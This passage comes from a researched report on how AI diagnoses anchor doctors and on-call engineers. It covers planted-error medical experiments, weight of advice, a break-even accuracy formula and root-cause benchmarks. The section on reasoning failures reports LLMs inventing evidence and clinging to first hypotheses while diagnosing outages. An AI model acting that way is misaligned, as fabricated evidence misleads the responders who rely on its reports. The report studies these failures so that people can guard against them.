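They also describe an earlier experiment by Hsieh and colleagues (2012), in which 32 graduate students used an aid for identifying which procedure to follow when a nuclear plant is operating abnormally. The aid reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. The students had backgrounds similar to those of newly hired operators, so the result may not apply to an experienced crew.

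All three experiments tested people who had an aid, but none is known to have included deliberately wrong advice, so we cannot tell from them how often an operator would catch a mistake. In the 2014 simulation, most of the nuclear crews kept thinking that only one generator was damaged, even without such an aid. An aid that named one generator might have made this worse, but nobody has tested that.

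### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical researchers have planted errors more often. In a 2023 mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI product would suggest how suspicious each image was, on radiologists' standard scale. The experimenters had written the suggestions themselves, and there was no AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

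| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, and their results differed much more when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the images with a wrong suggestion. An organisation that judged its staff only on cases where the AI was right would not see who could manage without it.

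The experiment did not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images with no suggestion, so the table does not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Sánchez also points out that real products make fewer errors than 12 in 40, and no patient depended on the radiologists' answers. The experiment shows that radiologists can be highly susceptible to wrong advice, but not how many cancers a hospital would miss.

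Another experiment that Sánchez describes does compare AI advice with no advice. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% without the AI. The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately included unusually many AI errors. Still, it measures automation bias that comes from an omission, like the payment provider's absence from the checkout message.

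*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had the original recommendations, and the other half had a set in which the experimenters had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

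Three other physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, and the difference after statistical adjustment was 14 percentage points. Participants' top-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. The second group also received sound recommendations in three of the six cases, so if the averages cover all six, the drop on the three flawed cases would have been about twice as large as the averages suggest.

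All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial shows that the training did not prevent the problem, but not whether it reduced it. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the 14-point difference could come from help that the second group did not get. The experimenters wrote the errors, so the trial measured how physicians responded to bad advice. ChatGPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer ones make fewer diagnostic errors, but a better model would mainly change how often physicians received bad advice.

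Other research suggests that wrong advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but incorrect advice made them much less accurate than they were without AI.

An AI system's diagnosis may mislead people even when they doubt it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases on their own, again after seeing a language model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnoses frequently stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The physicians also tended to rate these answers as neutral or poor, so many of them apparently noticed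 a problem. However, the estimate of the effect is extremely imprecise, and an unchanged diagnosis could also mean that a physician sensibly ignored the model.

Most of these experiments used written cases or stored images, which present all the evidence at once, whereas incident responders receive it gradually and decide what to look at next. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to incident response, because the AI made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses. The study found a sign of over-reliance.

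### Wrong advice from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to how people interpret such results. They point out that wrong information from a colleague also leads doctors to the wrong diagnosis. The physicians in Pakistan may therefore have shown how people respond to advice in general, and it may have mattered little that the advice came from a machine.

In one experiment that supports them, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but told some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. Sánchez reports that accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. The Veterans Affairs study is consistent with this, since a nurse's triage note seems to have influenced doctors with no machine involved.

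The objection corrects a common reading of the evidence, but it does not make wrong AI advice less harmful. An organisation may therefore be able to use what it already knows about handing over a case, such as asking a departing colleague which facts she has checked and which she has assumed. Comparing the tool with an ideal, unbiased responder is also unfair, because before the AI arrived, the checkout engineer might have begun with a colleague's message saying "looks like the DB again", which could also have been wrong.

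An AI tool still differs from a colleague because it can post a theory for every alert, while a colleague offers one only in some incidents. Everyone who opens the channel also reads the same message, so three engineers who might have started with different guesses may all start with the tool's diagnosis. An experiment that shows one physician one piece of advice cannot detect that loss of variety.

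### Measuring how far people move

In the mammography and ChatGPT experiments, a person's answer was either right or wrong. When people give a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved them. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the checkout engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that B is the root cause. The AI puts it at 90%, and she revises her estimate to 60%. Her weight of advice is (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 0.5. A value of 0 would mean that she ignored the AI, and 1 would mean that she adopted its estimate.

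The measure requires an initial estimate, made before the person sees the advice. A team whose AI posts first has no such estimate, so it cannot calculate the weight from its ordinary records. The formula also fails when the initial estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it gives erratic results when the two are close. The example uses probabilities because a person cannot move partway from one bare diagnosis, such as "database", to another.

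In a 2026 experiment, 28 pathology experts moved their estimates, on average, about halfway toward an AI's advice (a weight of advice of about 0.5), and the AI influenced them more under time pressure. Moving halfway can be sensible. If the expert and the AI are both unbiased and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination gives the AI a weight of h² / (h² + a²), where h and a are the typical sizes of the expert's and the AI's errors. The best weight is 0.5 if the two are equally accurate. If the AI's errors are typically half as large, the best weight is 0.8, and an expert who moves only halfway gives the AI too little influence.

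Experts make larger errors when rushed, so they should rely more on an AI whose accuracy has not changed. Some of their increased reliance on it under time pressure could therefore have been good judgement. To show anchoring, researchers would have to show that the experts moved further towards the AI's answer than the difference in accuracy justified.

The formula assumes that the AI's errors and the engineer's are unrelated, which is optimistic for an outage because the two often look at the same measurements. If the release log is missing from both the tool's inputs and the engineer's dashboard, both will favour B for the same reason, and their agreement adds little evidence for B.

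### When following the machine is sensible

The same problem affects an experiment that set out to measure anchoring on AI. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class, with predictions from a simple statistical model to help them. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) describes the method in detail and disputes the conclusion.

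The experimenters told the workers that the model was 85% accurate, then gave them 15 practice examples and revealed the correct answer after each one. They selected these examples so that the model was right about 85% of the time. The main test covered 36 students, and the experimenters reversed eight of the model's predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. Those with 25 seconds disagreed more often with the reversed predictions, and Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence that extra time reduces anchoring.

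Collins doubts the statistics, because the effect of time was barely significant and the experimenters had not published their analysis plan in advance. His main objection is that the workers had good reason to follow the model, since the experimenters had told them it was accurate and the practice examples had confirmed it. People who act on credible information are not biased merely because the information turns out to be false.

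A worker who believed the false figure would follow the model even when she had little reason to. Suppose she would be right 60% of the time on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the model's. If the model is 85% accurate, the probability that it is right and she is wrong is 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34, and the probability that she is right and it is wrong is 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09. The model is therefore right in 79% of their disagreements, and she should usually accept its answer. If the model is only 58% accurate, the two probabilities are 0.23 and 0.25, so neither answer is much more likely to be right when they disagree.

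In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues removed three useful facts from the model's inputs, including how long each student studied, but still showed them to the workers. Workers who had no model to consult were more accurate than the others on cases the model got wrong, which Rastogi and colleagues attribute to anchoring. Collins points out that these workers were much less accurate on cases the model got right. Across the versions of the experiment, whatever made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

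He argues that people more often give good advice too little weight. He cites a 2018 forecasting experiment in which participants could change ten of a statistical model's forecasts, and their changes made the forecasts worse. A medical trial in Sánchez's review is consistent with this. Fifty physicians, some with access to GPT-4, diagnosed complex written cases. Those with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the rest, while GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The trial did not establish why access helped so little, but the physicians may have anchored on their own first diagnoses and rejected correct suggestions that did not fit them.

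Collins's objection defeats the claim that the online workers showed a bias. It also weakens the mammography result, because the experimenters built up the radiologists' trust with ten correct suggestions in a row. The radiologists then had little reason to expect that nearly a third of the later suggestions would be wrong.

The same reasoning works less well for the pilots. They had also seen two good suggestions before the poor one, so some trust was reasonable. But they could see the storms on either side of the eastern route, and pilots know that forecasts can be wrong. A good record justifies trusting a tool at first, but not ignoring evidence against its answer. The pilot who chose the eastern route and then said he would prefer the western one seems to have had the information he needed but not used it in time. One pilot's remark is weak evidence, but it reflects anchoring more directly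 than the rate at which people agree with an AI.

The distinction affects what an organisation should do after responders follow a wrong diagnosis. If they trusted the tool because its supplier had exaggerated its accuracy, the organisation needs to give them the correct figure. That will not help if they already knew the correct figure and ignored evidence in front of them.

### Engineers and security analysts

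No published controlled experiment appears to have tested how a wrong AI diagnosis affects investigations by on-call engineers or security analysts. The direct evidence about outages is testimony, such as Palcuie's worry that newcomers at Anthropic would believe Claude's explanation of a traffic graph, and the warning from an engineer who tried ARGUS. These accounts make the problem plausible but do not show how common or damaging it is.

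The medical percentages are a poor substitute for data on incident responders. The experimenters made a third to a half of the advice wrong, and their participants used the tool for only a few minutes or hours. An on-call engineer may use the same tool for months and find out from postmortems when it was wrong. She could learn which kinds of diagnosis to doubt, as Palcuie did with the traffic graph. She could also see 50 correct diagnoses in a row and stop checking. The experiments do not show which is more likely, and a new member of the team would have neither experience.

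How easily people can check the AI's answer may matter more than their profession. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more in mammography and colonoscopy than in open-ended diagnosis partly because a doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to verify. If so, outages should be a favourable setting for AI diagnosis, because an engineer can call up most of the relevant data in seconds.

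The checkout incident shows a problem with that hope. The engineer can quickly confirm from a graph that the connections have run out, but not that the shortage is the root cause. This easy check could make her more confident in B without helping her find the 02:00 release.

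## Deciding whether responders should see an AI diagnosis

The wrong diagnosis of B wastes the checkout engineer's time, but a right diagnosis in the next incident could save her more. Her team has to decide what to show before it knows whether a diagnosis will be right. It can show the tool's diagnoses, hide them, or show only the data the tool has gathered. The best choice depends on how often the tool is right, how much time a right diagnosis saves, and how much a wrong one wastes.

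### Break-even accuracy

Let T be the average time that responders need to find the true cause unaided, and C the average time they need when the AI names it for them. C is more than zero because they still have to read the diagnosis and check it. When the AI is wrong, they lose the detour D, which is the time they spend pursuing the wrong diagnosis before abandoning it, and then they still need T. If the AI is right in a share q of incidents, the expected time is:

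qC + (1 − q)(D + T)

Setting this equal to T and solving for q gives the break-even accuracy, above which showing the diagnosis shortens incidents on average:

break-even accuracy = D / (D + T − C)

T − C is the time a right diagnosis saves. If a wrong diagnosis wastes as much time as a right one saves, at least half of the AI's diagnoses have to be right for them to be worth showing. If a wrong diagnosis wastes three times as much, at least three quarters have to be right.

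Suppose, for illustration, that incidents like the checkout failure take 60 minutes unaided and 15 minutes with a right diagnosis, and that a wrong diagnosis adds 45 minutes. Break-even accuracy is then 45 / (45 + 60 − 15), or 50%.

| Share of diagnoses that are right | Mean time with a 45-minute detour | Mean time with a 22.5-minute detour |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 75.0 minutes | 60.0 minutes |
| 42% | 67.2 minutes | 54.2 minutes |
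| 50% | 60.0 minutes | 48.8 minutes |
| 80% | 33.0 minutes | 28.5 minutes |

A tool that is right 42% of the time makes these incidents about seven minutes longer than having no AI, while one that is right 80% of the time nearly halves them. Halving the detour that follows a wrong diagnosis lowers break-even accuracy to 33%, so even the 42% tool becomes worth showing. For the 80% tool, halving the detour saves an average of 4.5 minutes per incident, so a safeguard that does this is worth having if it delays each incident by less than that. For a tool that is right only half the time, the same safeguard would be worth a delay of up to 11 minutes.

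### Long incidents, harmful repairs and shared errors

A few very long incidents can outweigh many short ones. In December 2024, Meta needed more than 50 engineers and 28 hours to recover from a single configuration change, according to its *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (2026), the summary of a conference talk. If one of the 80% tool's 20 wrong diagnoses in 100 incidents led to a 28-hour detour instead of a 45-minute one, the mean would rise from 33 minutes to 49. With two such detours it would reach 66 minutes, and the team would have done better without the tool. However, a right diagnosis that prevented one 28-hour incident would save as much time as 37 ordinary detours add.

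The formula also measures only time, not damage. A team can account for some harmful repairs by adding the time needed to undo them to D. If one wrong diagnosis in ten leads to a repair that takes two hours to undo, the average detour grows from 45 minutes to 57, and break-even accuracy rises to 56%. Deleted customer data is harder to express in minutes. However, a team that routinely reverses recent releases may stop the harm before anyone knows the cause, so a slow diagnosis matters less than the formula implies.

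The incidents that are hard for responders may also be hard for the AI. When the AI is wrong, responders need their full unaided time whether or not they see its diagnosis, so that time doesn't affect the decision. The decision depends instead on how long they would have taken alone on the incidents the AI gets right. If those are mostly easy ones that responders would have solved in 25 minutes, a right diagnosis saves 10 minutes instead of 45, and break-even accuracy rises from 50% to 82%. Shared blind spots, such as a release log that neither the AI nor the responders can see, can also lengthen the detour after a wrong diagnosis.

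### How accurate AI diagnoses of outages are

The 42% in the table is a historical figure from Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024), which reported how accurate a system for ranking possible causes was when an investigation opened. The figure covered only problems in the shared code behind Meta's web products. It also appears to count any case where the true cause was among the top five suggestions, so the first suggestion would have been right less often.

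AI models have improved a great deal since then. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested them on 90 failures from eight public collections. Each method received the system's data from before and during the failure and ranked the components most likely to be the root cause. A random ranking put a true cause first 5.5% of the time, compared with 39% for the best statistical method. Five published AI agents, whose designers had fixed parts of the investigation in advance, averaged between 16% and 53% on three mid-priced models. Simple programs that gave the same models the data and let them reason freely averaged between 65% and 77%. With a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the coding agent Codex reached 87%, or 89% when the model spent longer reasoning. A simpler program using Sol answered in 45 seconds and was right 86% of the time.

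With the illustrative times above, an accuracy of 87% would cut the mean incident from 60 minutes to 27. Several features of the test make that estimate optimistic for a live outage. People had caused most of the failures deliberately, and Bi and colleagues excluded cases with several faults at once, problems in the period beforehand or no visible evidence of the fault. An answer counted as right if it named the right component, even when it misdescribed the fault. Accuracy was lower when the root cause was a single machine or a single running copy of a program rather than a whole service. With only 90 cases, the margin of error on 87% is about seven points either way. But Bi and colleagues could not afford to test the most capable models, which might have done better.

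Weaker models were also inconsistent. Codex with the small model GPT-6 Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three runs through the same cases. It got about a third of the cases right on some runs and wrong on others, compared with 7–8% for Sol. A team that tests a tool using a weaker model only once could easily misjudge whether it is above or below break-even.

Other benchmarks give lower figures, partly because they are stricter. In Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), an AI model examines a saved record of a Kubernetes incident and lists every component responsible. It scores zero if it misses one and loses credit for each wrong component it adds. The best model scored 47% when the test launched in May 2026, and the top score on the later leaderboard, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, is 56.2%. These scores can't be used as q in the formula because they don't measure the share of first diagnoses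 that are right, but they show that a model often adds a false lead or misses part of the cause. Longer investigations did not help. One model averaged 83 steps and scored 30%, while another averaged 31 steps and scored 46%. Models that kept looking tended to report symptoms as additional causes.

A correct diagnosis may also lack supporting evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 failures in two systems. The best results were 78% and 68%, but in about 30% of cases GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it. A careful engineer would then have to find the evidence herself, which makes C longer, or she might reject a correct diagnosis.

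Companies that run such tools report lower accuracy on real infrastructure. *Diviner* (2026) describes an agent for large-scale infrastructure that found the exact root cause in 45% of scored cases and gave a useful lead in 60%. If only exact answers help, the illustrative incident would take 64.5 minutes on average, so the team should hide the diagnosis. If a useful lead helps as much as an exact answer, the incident would take 51 minutes, so the team should show it.

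Meta's recent figures are harder to interpret. ZenML's *AI Agents for Autonomous Incident Investigation and Mitigation in Large-Scale Infrastructure*, a summary of a Meta engineer's talk, reports that the agent's first hypothesis is right just over 40% of the time. Meta says the agent has cut the time from detection to mitigation, which used to average nine hours, by 60% across more than 1,000 incidents. The formula cannot produce that result, because even if every right diagnosis ended an incident instantly and wrong ones wasted no time, 40% accuracy would shorten incidents by only 40%, unless the AI was right mainly on the longest ones.

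Meta's explanation is that wrong hypotheses also help by ruling out causes that engineers would otherwise have investigated. This would make D negative in the formula. The agent also takes a few minutes to gather data that used to take an engineer 30 to 45 minutes, but that saving is less than a tenth of nine hours. Engineers can correct the agent and ask it to try again, so much of the benefit may come from later hypotheses. Meta describes no comparison group, so something else may also have shortened incidents over the same period. In its summary of the talk, Meta also says the agent matches senior on-call engineers about 80% of the time, but does not define a match.

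Meta's *DrP* (2025) reports that a separate platform for automating investigations shortened incidents by 20–80% across more than 300 teams. Neither account shows how much of the time saved comes from proposing a cause and how much from gathering data automatically. A team that hid the proposed cause would keep only the time saved by gathering data.

### How AI models reason badly about outages

To study why AI diagnoses fail, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran six openly available models through 48,000 simulated diagnoses on two software systems. Their paper, *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, lists 16 reasoning failures. Some are general, such as inventing evidence. Others involve misreading the data that software produces, or getting stuck while planning and using tools. The table shows how six of the failures could look in the checkout incident.

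| Reasoning failure | How it could look in the checkout incident |
|---|---|
| Confused provenance | The AI blames the database because the shortage appeared there |
| Temporal misordering | It blames payment time-outs that began after the connections ran out |
| Fabricated evidence | It cites a slow query that appears in no log |
| Arbitrary evidence selection | It reads the database's measurements and skips the release log |
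| Failure to update belief | It keeps B after learning that connections began climbing at 02:00 while traffic stayed flat |
| Anchoring | It settles on B at once and never considers A or C |

GPT-5 then searched 3,073 of the models' reasoning records for these failures, and two of the researchers checked a sample of its labels. University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, the team's own summary, lists invented evidence and insufficient evidence as the most common failures. Anchoring was among the clearest signs of a wrong answer. The share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower when a model had anchored. Hard incidents might cause both the anchoring and the wrong answers, so this comparison does not prove that one caused the other.

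The models were also weak by current standards. Even the best one ranked the correct component and fault type first in only 31% of cases on one system and 3.5% on the other. Their rate of anchoring is therefore weak evidence about today's leading models, but more capable models have shown similar habits. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) found that a standard diagnosis agent running on GPT-5.2 often left files unread and tended to choose the first anomaly it detected.

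*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) reports an experiment that gives better evidence that such habits cause errors. Fixed rules intervened when an agent showed one of several known failures. The rules improved the accuracy of the first answer in all 14 combinations of agent, model and test, with a median gain of 10.5 percentage points in the 12 combinations that used one of the two tests. Because the rules targeted several failures, the experiment does not isolate the effect of anchoring.

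An AI that has anchored on a hypothesis is a particular problem for the responder because its message will contain mostly evidence for that hypothesis. If the tool searched only the database, every link it gives her will lead to the database, and she may mistake a one-sided search for a thorough one.

Fixed investigation plans can cause a similar error. In one of Bi and colleagues' cases, a shop's inventory service had stopped receiving requests, and the shopping-cart service was logging refused connections to it. One published agent chose a built-in procedure with no step for reading logs, so it identified the cart service as the cause. Models that could choose their own queries found the log entries and identified the inventory service.

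That result complicates an argument by Coroot, a company that sells monitoring software, reported by InfoQ. Coroot gave eleven models a prepared summary of one failure, including some misleading signals, and all three leading commercial models found the cause. Its engineer concluded that reasoning is "basically solved" and that the remaining work is preparing the right data, but the test covered only one scenario. In Bi and colleagues' larger test, Sol was right 74% of the time when it received a prepared package of evidence and 87% when it could search for itself through Codex. The quality of the data matters, but a model seems to do better when it can look for more evidence than when it has to rely on what someone selected.

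### New faults and unfamiliar systems

A tool's average performance on past incidents may overstate how well it will do on a new kind of fault. Gopal and Krishnan analysed an AI's mistakes on one copy of a software system and turned them into rules for telling the system's faults apart. When they applied the rules to a second copy with the same structure and the same kinds of fault, the share of cases that the AI got completely right rose from 14.1% to 35.9%. With rules that a model wrote from only the names of the faults and measurements, the share was 19.2%. Much of the gain therefore came from having seen how each fault appeared in that system's data, which nobody can have seen for a fault that has never happened.

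*MATERO-RCA* (2026) provides similar evidence from industrial equipment. It presents a method that learns how a plant normally behaves and then looks for the origin of a fault. Of the nine errors in one analysis, seven involved faults that spread in ways almost absent from the data on normal behavior. In those seven cases, the method still identified the true causes but also listed one of their effects as a cause. Responders could waste time on the extra item, though probably less than they would on a completely wrong diagnosis.

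An unfamiliar system may be less of a problem for an AI model than an unfamiliar fault. In *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026), a small model trained on data from one banking system identified the faulty component in three systems it had never seen about as accurately as a larger model built for the task. It could do this because its input compared each measurement with the normal level for the same system. However, the model also received a list of each new system's components and possible fault types, so the test did not include unanticipated faults.

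None of these experiments measured accuracy on new faults in live outages. Those outages probably take people the longest to solve, so a correct diagnosis would save the most time there, but a wrong one could waste a lot of time. A team can reasonably show responders the AI's diagnosis for recurring problems that the AI has diagnosed well before. For unfamiliar alerts, the team could show only the gathered data until it knows more.

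A team can measure its tool's accuracy by running it without showing responders the results, then comparing its diagnoses with later postmortems. This gives q for each type of incident but not the detour, because nobody has followed the tool's wrong diagnoses.

### When ignoring the AI costs more than anchoring

If the AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, withholding its diagnosis can do more harm than showing it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

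If physicians always adopted the AI's answer on 100 of the very hard cases, they would be wrong in 17, so they would lose at most 17 diagnoses that they would have got right alone. Overall, they would still get 47 more cases right than they would alone. On 100 of the emergency cases, they would lose at most 20 correct diagnoses and get 33 more cases right overall. Complete deference sounds like the worst form of anchoring, but it would produce far more correct diagnoses than ignoring the AI.

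An earlier version of the comparison was less fair to the physicians. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that Microsoft's system solved up to 85% of the journal's cases. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* notes that the 21 physicians solved 19.9%, but could not use textbooks or search engines, or consult colleagues. In the 2026 study, physicians had reference materials and did better, but the AI still had a large lead.

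The 2026 study compared the AI with physicians working without it, so it does not show how physicians would use its advice. Collins would expect some of them to reject the advice when it was right, as physicians with access to GPT-4 may have done in the trial Sánchez describes. Outage benchmarks rarely include people, so an accuracy of 87% does not show how much better or worse an on-call engineer would have done with the same data.

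*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested people with and without AI advice. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. Courts in Los Angeles review thousands of requests for default judgments in debt cases each year, and court lawyers spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements. In the study, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then each reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes per case. Half of the reviews came from students who had an AI assistant, which judged whether the case met each requirement and cited the relevant passage or table.

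Students with the AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students without it and took 25.9% less time per requirement. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a question that the other students answered correctly. But they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from right recommendations than they lost from wrong ones.

| Legal requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
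|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amounts requested match the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The AI was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements in the study, including the three not shown. Students with the AI slightly outperformed the AI alone on six of the seven. This advantage was not statistically significant, but it would be expected if people and the AI made partly different mistakes. On the seventh, checking that the amounts matched, students with the AI improved only about a sixth as much as they could have by copying its answers.

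Worledge and colleagues saw the largest time savings on tasks that required searching many pages for a particular fact. Checking a date on a cited page takes much less time than finding the page, so a correct recommendation saves a lot of time and a wrong one is easy to catch. In the formula, C and D are both short. An outage tool could offer the same advantage if it cited evidence that established the cause, such as the release log entry in the checkout incident.

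## Choosing how many hypotheses to show

Suppose the team that runs the checkout service decides to show its tool's diagnoses. At 02:10 the tool gives the database (cause B) a probability of 60%, the 02:00 configuration release (A) 25%, and the payment provider (C) 15%. If the tool posts only B, the on-call engineer gets the most likely answer but isn't told that it has a 40% chance of being wrong. If it posts all three, she sees the release before she commits to the database as the cause. Even so, a list may not prevent anchoring, because in experiments people have often followed the first entry or stopped looking for causes the list left out.

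### Four displays

| Display | What the checkout engineer would see |
|---|---|
| One cause | The database has run out of connections |
| One cause with an explanation | The same cause, with the reasoning: connections reached the limit, requests had to wait, and checkouts failed |
| Ranked differential | B, A and C in order of probability, with a line of justification for each |
| Evaluative AI | No recommendation; she picks a cause and sees the evidence for and against it |

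When a tool recommends a cause, the engineer has to judge both what is wrong with the checkout and whether to trust the tool. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) calls this usual approach "recommend and defend", because the system gives an answer and then explains why it is correct. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI in 2023 to keep her attention on the incident. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, describe it as presenting competing hypotheses with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation.

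### What a useful differential contains

The entries in a differential have to be different causes, since a list of three versions of B would keep the engineer looking at the database. They also have to be causes rather than symptoms. The release made the database run out of connections, so if B meant only that the database had run out, A and B would both be true. For the tool's percentages to add up to 100%, B has to mean that the database ran out for some other reason. Two entries are worth listing separately if they call for different repairs or predict different results for some check.

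Each entry also needs the evidence against it, because supporting evidence is easy to find for any plausible cause. For instance, the full database is consistent with a rush of customers, and an engineer who does not see that traffic was flat has no reason to reject that explanation.

The list should come with a discriminating check, one whose result would differ between the leading causes. The database graph is a poor choice because both A and B would probably show up on it as exhausted connections. Suppose the probability of seeing exhaustion is 0.9 if A is the cause, 0.95 if B is, and 0.3 if C is. When the engineer sees exhaustion, she multiplies each cause's probability by the matching figure, which gives 0.225 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.045 for C. She then divides each by their total, 0.84, to get updated probabilities of about 0.27, 0.68 and 0.05. The graph nearly rules out C, the payment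 provider, but barely helps her choose between A and B.

She would learn much more by undoing the release on one machine. Suppose this stops the machine's errors with probability 0.9 under A, 0.1 under B and 0.05 under C.

| Cause | At 02:10 | After the graph shows exhaustion | If the machine's errors then stop | If they continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: configuration release | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
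| B: database | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| C: payment provider | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

If the errors stop, A overtakes B. If they continue, she has much better reason than before to return to the database. A restart alone could also stop the errors for a few minutes, so she should restart a second machine without undoing the release and compare the two. A would have reached 0.77 even if she had never opened the graph, so the graph did not help her choose between the release and the database.

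Finally, the list should include "none of these". Suppose the engineer discovers that the errors affect only customers using one version of the shop's mobile app, a pattern with a probability of just 2% under each of A, B and C. A tool that divides 100% among those three causes will leave B at 60%, because the pattern is equally unlikely under all of them, even though none of them explains it. If the tool had reserved 10% for unlisted causes, and the pattern has a 50% probability under an unlisted cause, "none of these" would rise from 10% to 74%.

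### Radiologists with one diagnosis or five

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three of the displays directly. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a New England Journal of Medicine quiz, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

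| Display | AI's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed the AI's first diagnosis when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five-item differential | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases where the AI's explanation was correct and cases where it was not. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. The last column shows that radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis at least twice as often when it headed a list of five as when it appeared alone. Doctors use such lists, called differentials, to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, but here they seem to have had the opposite effect.

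Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete. They cite Fischhoff's research on fault trees (diagrams that branch into the possible causes of a failure) as evidence that people are less likely to notice an omission when more options are listed. This could apply to the four cases in which the correct diagnosis was missing from the AI's list. In three other cases, the correct diagnosis was on the list but not at the top, and the order may have misled the radiologists.

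The formats are harder to compare than the table suggests, because GPT-4 gave different answers in different formats. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases for the differential group and in four for the group that saw reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for whether the AI was right. But the differential did slightly better when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy in those cases was 95.8% with the differential, 94.0% with reasoning, 89.6% with one diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. This analysis leaves out the cases where the AI was right in some formats and wrong in others, which are the ones where the choice of format mattered most. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a list prevents anchoring, but weaker reason to think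 that a list causes it.

Radiologists in all three AI groups found the help about equally useful, so a team cannot find the safest display by asking its engineers which one they like. The experiment also left out the main advantage of a differential, which is that it helps people decide what to check next, because the radiologists could not order another scan. An engineer who sees A and B side by side can test them by undoing the release on one machine.

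### When explanations help

Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and 25–31% of the time when they saw the diagnosis with little else, so their gain from the reasoning does not show that it helped them catch errors. It appears to have helped with that only when compared with the differential. Compared with a single diagnosis, the gain seems to have come from better advice and from radiologists accepting it more often when it was right.

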